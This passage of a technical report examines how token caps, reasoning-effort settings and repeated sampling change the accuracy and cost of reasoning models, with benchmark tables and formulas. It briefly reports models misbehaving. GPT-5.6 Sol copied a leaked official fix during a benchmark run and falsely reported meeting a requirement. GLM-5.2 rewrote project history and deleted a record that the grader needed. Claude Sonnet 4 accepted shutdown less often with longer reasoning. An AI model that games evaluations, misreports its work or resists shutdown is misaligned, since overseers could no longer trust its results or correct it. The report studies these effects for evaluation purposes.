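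This detail also makes a large difference for a newer reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues tested it with a plain cap and with a forced answer at the end in *Budget Internalization* (2026). The two columns for each test use matched totals of generated tokens, excluding the prompt. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with hidden tests.

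| Generated tokens (approx.) | AIME, plain cap | AIME, forced answer | GPQA, plain cap | GPQA, forced answer | LiveCodeBench, plain cap | LiveCodeBench, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 60.3% | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| 8,000 | 5.6% | 21.7% | 31.3% | 66.8% | 19.6% | 29.5% |
| 16,000 | 34.4% | 45.6% | 69.5% | 75.8% | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| 32,000 | 65.0% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
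| 64,000 | – | 79.4% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 44.4% | 54.3% |

When the model is forced to answer after 4,000 tokens, it scores 60.3% on graduate science questions, because by then it has usually found a likely answer and is still checking it. Under a plain cap of the same length, it appears to have almost no ability in the subject. An evaluator who uses a plain cap will therefore underestimate what a competent operator can get from a small token budget.

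Forcing an answer helps much less on AIME. At a quarter of the largest budget, Qwen3.5-4B retains 0.95 of its accuracy on GPQA, 0.67 on LiveCodeBench and 0.57 on AIME. At a sixteenth, it retains 0.76, 0.36 and 0.12. The AIME ratios are well below those for R1-32B, which retained 0.76 at a quarter of its best budget. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size, training and age, but the likely reason is that Qwen3.5-4B makes good use of far more tokens and so loses more accuracy when they are limited. Its accuracy was still rising between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, a range in which R1-32B would have gained nothing.

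### Caps that a model never reaches

A cap affects only responses that would otherwise exceed it. If a model's longest response to a set of questions is 3,000 tokens, caps of 4,000 and 40,000 give the same results.

This explains why *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) found only small gains from a larger thinking budget, despite the steep curves above. The paper tested 27 combinations of model and reasoning setting on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. Switching reasoning on raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, from 61.2% to 73.9%, but added only 2.1 points for Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4. With reasoning on, raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four models.

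The models used little of the larger budget, averaging between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the 8,192 available. Raising the cap eightfold increased actual use by only 342 to 788 tokens per question. Cutting the cap by a factor of eight therefore saves far less than seven-eighths of the compute, though it also loses almost no accuracy on these questions. Retained capability is meaningful only when considered together with the number of tokens the model actually wrote.

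The size of the first step also varies considerably. GPT-5.4 retains 0.83 of its accuracy with no reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 retains 0.97. With the small budget, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 406 reasoning tokens per question and got exactly the same score as with none. These are multiple-choice questions, which allow for guessing, and the plateau may not carry over to open-ended problems.

The guide *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of server-side token caps. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In a separate test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left about 99.5% of 1,319 answers unchanged and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens.

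A cap can also make little difference because the problem is beyond the model. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) tested general-purpose models on proving that pieces of code are equivalent, at their highest reasoning effort and with a limit of 128,000 output tokens. The median response was 60,800 to 114,000 tokens long, depending on the model. Most responses ended on their own before the limit, and nearly all of them failed, so a larger budget would have changed little. On 21 tasks that have a one-line proof, the models still wrote a median of 36,700 to 71,000 tokens, never hit the limit, and mostly failed.

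So the token budget matters most for questions between these extremes, which a model can solve but not quickly. Two operators with the same model and budget may lose very different amounts of capability because one has more questions of this kind.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy at the end of their curves to overthinking, in which a model reaches a right answer and then abandons it. In one AIME problem, R1-32B had the correct count, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had reasoned that it might have overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer turned wrong, and judged that the model had explicitly rejected the right answer in its reasoning in 54 of them. In another 16, it had tried a second method and made a mistake.

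They also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right. The published counts are hard to believe, though. From 12,000 tokens onwards, they list 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. With 60 problems, a net loss of 55 would have wiped out every right answer, yet accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The individual cases are therefore better evidence that overthinking happens than the counts are of how often it happens.

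When R1-32B chose its own response length, it answered correctly in 71.9% of responses under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those over 12,000. But these responses were to different questions, and harder questions draw longer responses, so the lower accuracy may be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the length of the responses.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, avoided this by comparing responses to the same question. They drew five responses to each question, ranked them by length, and averaged the accuracy at each rank, so every question counts equally among the shortest and longest responses. In a second set-up, they explicitly asked the models to do more reasoning or less.

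"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" tested models on tasks where longer thinking was expected to lower accuracy. One kind was a simple counting question surrounded by irrelevant details. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add some statements about probabilities or a few lines of Python code, and then ask how many fruits you have. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. Claude Opus 4's fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. The models kept returning to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

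Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave extra weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this. The third kind of task was logic puzzles in which the model had to work out who lives where from a list of clues. In the longest responses, the model often tested one hypothesis after another and doubted sound deductions.

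Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to safety-related questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether it would mind being shut down, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. Most other models and questions showed no clear trend, but an evaluator still can't assume that a model's answers to such questions will be the same at small and large budgets.

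This pattern, known as inverse scaling, is not the general rule. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and DeepSeek R1's collapse on the counting task did not occur when they set the reasoning budget themselves. Irrelevant context seems to be an important trigger. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also compared shorter and longer responses, using four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With distractors, they were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. An operator who has to keep the thinking short may therefore lose no accuracy when the context contains distractors.

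### How thinking grows with the size of a problem

Difficulty ratings like those in MATH-500 are rough. Making a single kind of problem larger varies difficulty more exactly. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs). The tasks were adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets match, deciding whether a string of n digits has an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list of n. The size n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size.

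Among correct responses, length grew roughly as a power of the problem's size:

length ≈ A × n^α

On the list task, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so a list twice as long took 1.43 to 1.48 times as many tokens. Because token use grew more slowly than list length, halving the token budget cuts the longest list that fits by more than half, to about 0.26 to 0.30 times its original length.

The chance of success also fell as problems grew, roughly exponentially towards a floor, at a rate that depended strongly on the model. On addition, most of the decline happened over about 26 terms for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. But the larger models did not write shorter correct responses. A thief or licensee can therefore expect a stronger model to solve larger problems, but not necessarily with fewer tokens per problem. These results cover one model family and four simple tasks, and later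 training may have improved efficiency.

Some problems unavoidably require more thinking as they get larger. *Reasoning about Reasoning* proves, for a mathematical model of how language models process text, that the thinking needed to decide whether two points in a network are connected must grow with the size of the network. For such problems, an operator can save only so many tokens by switching to a more concise model.

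Models do not always think longer when a problem requires it. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) varied the number of steps in a deduction. GPT-5.4-mini stayed under 20,000 output tokens at every depth. Qwen3.6-27B's output peaked at depths of 8 to 10 steps, then fell to about 40,000 tokens, roughly half of the 82,000 allowed. Kimi K2.6's output peaked at around 16 steps. Qwen3.5 wrote more as the problems got deeper, but its deductions did not necessarily improve. An analyst therefore can't infer a problem's difficulty from the number of tokens a model spends on it.

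### Training a model to fit a small budget

An operator can also change the curve itself by training the model further. Telling the model its token budget is much less effective. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B that it had 4,000 tokens, its average AIME response only shrank from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens.

The researchers then trained the model on mathematics problems with a hard cap of 4,000 tokens and no reward for unfinished responses. This raised its AIME accuracy by 34.8 points at that budget but lowered it by 30.2 points at a budget of 64,000 tokens. At the larger budget, its responses now averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and appending "Wait" to make it continue did not restore the lost accuracy. The researchers call this budget internalization.

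Accuracy fell only slightly where the original model had been overthinking. After training with an 8,000-token cap, the model scored 2.2 points lower on GPQA and 1.0 point lower on LiveCodeBench at the 64,000-token budget, while its average response shrank from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on GPQA and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. For an operator with few accelerators and similar work, the shorter responses are well worth the lost accuracy.

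Such training can make the retained-capability ratio misleading. In one run, a model trained with an 8,000-token cap scored 50.4% on AIME at that budget and 56.5% at 64,000 tokens, a ratio of 0.89. The original model scored 9.2% and 78.8% at the same budgets, a ratio of 0.12. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from the higher score at 8,000 tokens, but part of it comes from the lower score at 64,000. To measure how much capability an operator loses when compute is limited, an analyst should divide by the best score that any version of the model reaches, here 78.8%, which gives 0.64.

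### Do the curves hold for frontier models?

The full curves above come from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For larger models from 2026, the closest published figures on this kind of work are mostly pairs of points. They also compare reasoning-effort settings, which developers train into a model, rather than fixed caps.

*Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), a paper on chip design, collects two such pairs from Chinese developers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at a low effort setting and 76.3% at the highest, which uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens. It keeps 88% of its accuracy with 40% of the tokens. Interpolating between Zhou and colleagues' AIME figures gives 86% for R1-32B at 40% of its best budget, which is surprisingly close for such different models and tests. GLM-5.3 scores 31.4% on its developer's coding benchmark with about 50,000 output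 tokens per task and 34.5% with about 75,000. It keeps 91% of its accuracy with two-thirds of the tokens, somewhat less than the 96% that R1-32B keeps on AIME.

These pairs suggest that moderate cuts in token use reduce accuracy about as much in frontier-scale models as in small ones. They provide little evidence about severe cuts, because neither pair goes below 40% of the model's highest token use. R1-32B and Qwen3.5-4B lost the most accuracy on AIME below a quarter of their highest token use, and an operator with a tenth or a hundredth of the usual compute might have to work in that range. An analyst with access to the model can measure accuracy there directly by running the same questions at several budgets, forcing an answer at each limit, and recording how many tokens the model wrote.

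## What low and high reasoning effort settings change

An operator can often make a model think less by lowering its reasoning-effort setting, without imposing a cap or retraining the model. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) counts roughly five or six settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The names usually range from "none" or "low" to "xhigh" (extra high) or "max".

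### How a model learns to follow the setting

DeepSeek describes its method in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The setting is a number *b* from 1 to 100, which appears in a line of instructions at the start of the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each training problem several times at each of several effort levels. An answer earns its usual reward minus a penalty for the reasoning tokens it used:

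penalty = min(C, k(b) × length / L)

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here L is a reference length, C is the largest deduction allowed, and k₀ is the penalty rate at b_min, the lowest effort level in training. Each time the effort level *b* rises by τ, the penalty rate falls by a factor of about 2.7. The training program compares each answer only with others written at the same effort level.

The penalty determines when it pays to stop. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the penalty at low effort is 0.02 per thousand tokens. Another thousand tokens is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2 percentage points. If the penalty at high effort is 0.002, a gain of just over 0.2 points is enough. DeepSeek also works out what happens if the benefit of further thinking fades exponentially, with *s* as the number of tokens over which it fades:

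extra length ≈ (s / τ) × (increase in b)

Thinking stays useful for longer on a hard problem, so *s* is larger and a higher setting adds more tokens. The measurements are broadly consistent with this. Raising effort from 25 to 100 added about 6,800 tokens per response on AIME 2026 and 57,000 on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems. Responses became 2.5 to 3 times as long on both.

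Training teaches the model to finish in fewer tokens at low effort, but it can still write at length where that helps. A token cap gives every problem the same maximum and can stop the model before it has an answer. An operator with a strict limit on memory or time still needs a cap, though, because low effort sets no fixed limit and the operator can't be sure how many tokens a response will take.

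Other developers use different methods. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, note that Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for each problem, while Qwen3 interrupts its thinking. "Low" therefore means different things on different models. On DeepSeek's public service it means an effort of 50, but someone running the weights can choose any number.

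### One model from effort 25 to effort 100

At effort 25, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps 88% of its average accuracy, but the share it keeps varies widely between tests. In the table, DeepSWE is a set of long software-engineering tasks.

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Retained capability at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89.6% | 90.9% | 0.99 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% | 0.91 |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% | 0.89 |
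| MathArena Apex | 25.3% | 65.6% | 0.39 |

On GPQA, setting effort to 25 reduces token use by at least half and lowers the score by 1.3 points. On MathArena Apex, the same setting reduces token use by two-thirds but also reduces the number of correct answers by more than half.

Raising the effort setting to between 60 and 80 brings most of the gain in accuracy, with less than half the tokens used at the maximum of 100. The last step to 100 makes agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement. When DeepSeek repeated its two agent tests in three harnesses, token use rose with each increase in effort, but success rates often stalled or dipped at intermediate settings.

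### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Sun and colleagues examined such dips task by task. They tested four closed models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5) and four open-weight ones (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash), changing only the effort setting. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 and four at each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The models also attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks an agent to fix problems in real software projects. On these two agent benchmarks, the budget allowed only one attempt per task at each setting.

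Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three sizes, solved 49.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort and 70.8% at xhigh. But models sometimes failed tasks at a higher setting that they had solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new Terminal-Bench tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

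Some of these reversals are bound to be due to chance, as Sun and colleagues stress. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task at each setting, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. Twenty-six such tasks would produce an average of six or seven losses and as many gains, close to Sol's results. If each of Sol's 13 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

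Repeated runs reduce this problem but do not remove it. DeepSWE's published results include four attempts per task at each setting, and Sun and colleagues counted one of its 113 tasks as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve between high and xhigh, falling from 90 tasks solved to 85. Reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict, so the researchers do not claim that more effort makes any particular task harder. A gap of a few points between neighbouring settings is also weak evidence of a real difference. With 89 tasks and one run each, the 95% confidence interval for Sol's score at xhigh runs from 73% to 89%.

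### What extra effort costs on easy tasks

The evidence on cost is stronger. For each model and benchmark, Sun and colleagues selected the tasks that the model solved at every setting. Extra effort could not raise the success rate on these tasks, so any spending beyond the cheapest setting was unnecessary. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Typical increases were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, moving from low to xhigh raised the cost 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3-fold for Claude Sonnet 5.

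On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Sol wrote more at each step and took more steps, with 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7. Because it reread a longer record over more calls, the input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money, and for agents the cheapest setting may well be low effort. On the tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, apparently because it needed many more steps when it couldn't think between them. Turning reasoning off eliminated the charge for reasoning tokens, but the input charge was twelve times as high as at low effort and the total was 4.58 times as high. An operator with its own hardware can avoid some of this cost by keeping the cache, but it still has to wait for the extra steps.

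### When high effort finds an existing answer

Models appear to solve problems better at high effort partly because they search better. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the histories of real projects, and the original test environment contained each project's full history, including the fix that the agent was supposed to write. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In one xhigh run, it worked on its own solution, then found the official one, copied it over its own file and checked that the two matched. That run cost 5.3 times as much as a run with reasoning off that solved the same task without looking at the fix.

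Sun and colleagues then removed the project histories and restricted network access. Sol's success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at xhigh effort, but only from 61.4% to 59.1% at low effort. Raising effort from low to xhigh had seemed to let Sol solve seven more of the 44 tasks in the original environment, but it added none in the corrected one.

All eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their highest setting in the corrected environment, where they had no access to the fixes. DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained from more effort there, rising from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max. A leaky benchmark inflates scores most at high effort, which makes low effort look worse than it is. Sol's retained capability at low effort is 0.79 with the leak, but 0.96 without it when measured against Sol's best setting.

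High effort also led agents to check their own work more, which did not always help. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At max, it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the grader required.

### Starting low and escalating after a failure

Since low effort is enough for many tasks, an operator can try it first. Sun and colleagues evaluated a simple rule: run the task at the lowest reasoning setting, check the result, and if it fails, start afresh at the highest setting. Let *p* be the share of tasks that low effort solves and *q* the share of the remainder that the highest setting then solves. Then

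success = p + (1 − p) × q

cost per task = c_low + (1 − p) × c_top

where c_low is the average cost of a first attempt and c_top the average cost of a retry. If retries cost no more than other runs at the highest setting, the rule is cheaper than always using that setting whenever c_low is less than p × c_top.

For Sol on Terminal-Bench, *p* is about 0.76, and low effort costs about 0.40 times as much as xhigh on the tasks that every setting solves. The formula gives a cost of 0.64 times that of xhigh, a saving of 36%. Sun and colleagues calculated a saving of only 17.4% from the recorded runs, presumably because the tasks that fail at low effort are harder and cost more than average to run again. Success rose from 83.0% to 88.6% because the rule keeps every task that low effort solves.

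Across all models and benchmarks, the rule solved at least as many tasks as the highest setting alone. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, four models became cheaper to run and four became more expensive, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88.3% more.

The rule sometimes allows a second attempt, which gives it an advantage over a single run. To separate the effect of the second attempt from that of the higher effort, Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare three policies, each with one retry after a failure. The "top" setting is xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, where it is max. GLM-5.2 has no low setting, so its "low" runs use high.

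| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

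Two attempts at the top setting solve the most tasks. When Sol starts at a low setting, it solves 96% as many tasks for 63% of the cost, which is a good trade-off for an operator with limited compute.

Rerunning only the failed tasks at a higher setting depends on a verifier. Suppose low effort solves 76 of 100 tasks, and the highest setting would solve half of the other 24. With a perfect verifier, the operator reruns those 24 and ends with 88 solved. If the verifier wrongly passes half of the failures, only 12 tasks get a second run and the total is 82. Without a verifier, the operator doesn't know which 24 to rerun. It can accept the 76, or run every task at the highest setting and have no way to choose between the two results when they conflict.

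A model is a poor substitute for a verifier. When Sun and colleagues asked models to pick an effort level from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random. A model's report on its finished work can also be wrong. In a highest-effort run on one Terminal-Bench task, Sol reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it did not. Escalation therefore suits code with a good set of tests much better than work that only an expert can judge, such as a research summary.

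### Models that gain nothing from more effort

Two other benchmarks from late 2026 show how much the value of effort depends on the model. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory reports. The agent must find out what is true, often from a screenshot, then repair the system and hand over properly, normally within 20 steps. The paper tests ten of the models at three effort settings, and the table gives the share of tasks passed by six of those ten. The last column compares total tokens, which appear to include input.

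| Model | Low | Medium | High | Tokens, high ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% | 25.3% | 25.2% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 17.7% | 19.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 1.3 |

Most differences between settings are within a few points, with standard errors of up to 1.8 points. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 clearly improved, but Gemini 3.5 Flash lost more than three-quarters of its successes. Gemini ran out of steps on 89.2% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 5. Lai and colleagues attribute this to loops in which the model kept thinking and repeating tool calls without finishing the task.

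The same divergence appears in a task without agent steps. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and asked which hidden controls someone had operated at each of six stages. An answer counted only if all six stages were right. From low to high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 200 questions rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

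Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect of higher reasoning effort varied with the apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a device that shows mechanical stress through polarised light. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall is two answers and could easily be chance, while the rise of six answers is less likely to be. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model that thinks for longer may take in more details of an image without interpreting them correctly.

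An operator therefore can't assume that the highest setting gives a model's best performance. An evaluator who tests only that setting could also underestimate what a model can do, as the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash show.

### What an operator loses by staying at low effort

Seven of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested have a low effort setting. The table shows each model's score at that setting divided by its best score at any setting they ran.

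| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Inkling | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.99 | – | 0.81 | 0.75 |

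The median ratio is about 0.8 on AIME and both agent benchmarks, and 0.9 on GPQA. The denominator is the best of several noisy scores, which makes the loss look slightly larger than it is. However, the researchers did not run the closed models at the max effort setting because of the price, and a higher score there would lower the ratios.

Giving up a fifth of the success rate is usually worth it for an operator with a long queue of ordinary tasks. Suppose Sol's 2.5-fold cost difference between xhigh and low effort on easy Terminal-Bench tasks holds for all the benchmark's tasks, and prices track accelerator time. The hardware that can run 100 tasks at xhigh can then run 250 at low effort, and solves about 190 instead of 82.

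Low effort loses this advantage when the tasks are hard for the model. On MathArena Apex, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used about 115,000 tokens per right answer at effort 25 and 131,000 at effort 100. The lower setting used only slightly fewer tokens per right answer, and it produced fewer than half as many right answers. On DeepSWE, low effort was the less efficient setting for GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved about one task per dollar with two low-effort attempts and 1.7 with two attempts at xhigh.

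An operator with only a few hard problems has little reason to use low effort. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average response on MathArena Apex at full effort was 86,100 tokens, which takes less than 15 minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second. Even a single server running the model at that speed could handle a few dozen such problems a day at full effort.

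## What is lost with few samples and little search

Even at full effort, a model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next, because it chooses each token partly at random. An operator with plenty of hardware can run many attempts and keep one that works. The loss from running only a few depends on how often the model succeeds and whether there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

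### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 18% with 10 attempts and 87% with 100. If the chance per attempt is 40%, 10 attempts are enough to raise it above 99%. Cutting 100 attempts to 10 therefore loses almost nothing on the easier task but about four-fifths of the success rate on the harder one.

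An operator who can recognise a success can stop at the first one, which reduces the average number of attempts to pass@k divided by p. The easier task then takes 2.5 attempts on average with a limit of 10, and the harder one takes 43 with a limit of 100.

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a sample. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out the standard method, which comes from OpenAI's work on its Codex model. The evaluator runs n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c that succeed. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n,

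pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is estimated as one minus the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain none, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Small samples easily miss rare successes. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, 20 attempts will all fail two-thirds of the time, and an evaluator could then conclude that the model can't solve a task that an operator with 100 attempts would probably solve.

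### Why the average over many tasks rises slowly

Benchmark averages usually climb slowly, even though the curve for a single task climbs steeply. A hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of four kinds of task shows why.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
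| Average | 11% | 34% | 59% | 83% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 24 points to the average score, because it makes a harder group of tasks solvable. Cutting attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers scores by at most 2 points on the two easier groups, but by 65 and 29 points on the two harder ones.

Real benchmarks have a similar mix. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with k, but the average failure rate across problems falls much more slowly because of a long tail of very hard problems. This mix can greatly change a forecast. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, its pass@10 would be 96%, but it is actually 61% because the model almost never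 solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Repeated sampling in 2024 and now

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics, formal proofs and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. One attempt therefore solved 28% as many tasks as 250 did. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

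Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one attempt with GPT-4o ($10.80 in total versus $39) and solved more of the tasks (29.6% versus 24.0%). But repeated sampling did not help models that lacked the skill altogether. The Pythia models, which had probably seen too little code in training, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

Reasoning models still gain from repeated attempts. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, collected 80 responses to each of 120 competition problems from 20 configurations of open-weight reasoning models. The median pass@k rose from 56.5% with one attempt to 82.1% with 80. One attempt thus achieved 69% of the 80-attempt score, a far larger share than in the SWE-bench example, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

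### Choosing one answer from many

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but an operator usually has to choose one answer. Brown and colleagues found that choosing the right answer could be harder than generating it. When they went from 100 to 10,000 attempts with Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing an answer without a checker, using voting and a scoring model, but even the most improved method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over this range.

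The simplest way to choose is majority voting. Software extracts the final answer from each attempt, converts equivalent answers to the same form and returns the most common one. With enough attempts, this is the model's most likely answer. Voting is therefore almost certain to find a right answer that comes up 30% of the time if no wrong answer exceeds 10%, but if one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, more attempts make voting more likely to return that answer. In Brown and colleagues' tests, voting stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

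*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that the answer small models give most often to a hard science question is often wrong. According to its figures, cited by Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for one model and 65.7% for another. Voting removes the chance that a single attempt had of getting such questions right.

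Althoubi also tested how reasoning affects voting by running Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, eight times per problem. With thinking on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, which makes errors harder to outvote. But thinking also cut the share of problems on which most answers were wrong, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500 voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

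Voting can correct even fewer mistakes in frontier models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), they gave the same answer in all five attempts on 89% to 97% of questions from the American law-school entrance test, and when they were wrong, they usually repeated the mistake every time. Voting corrected GPT-5's answer on only 18 of 1,037 questions. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise found that the gains from voting level off early on modern models and sometimes reverse.

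A scoring model, or reward model, can pick out a right answer that is not the most common one. It scores each attempt, and the operator submits either the highest-scoring attempt or the answer with the highest total score across attempts. Every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to score too highly, so accuracy levels off at the share of right answers among the highest scorers, and may fall before it does. Hariri and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they used a crude score, the average log-probability that the model had given to its own tokens. Choosing by this score from 80 responses by Qwen3-30B lowered accuracy to 65.8%, from 75.6% with a single response, although pass@80 was 91.7%.

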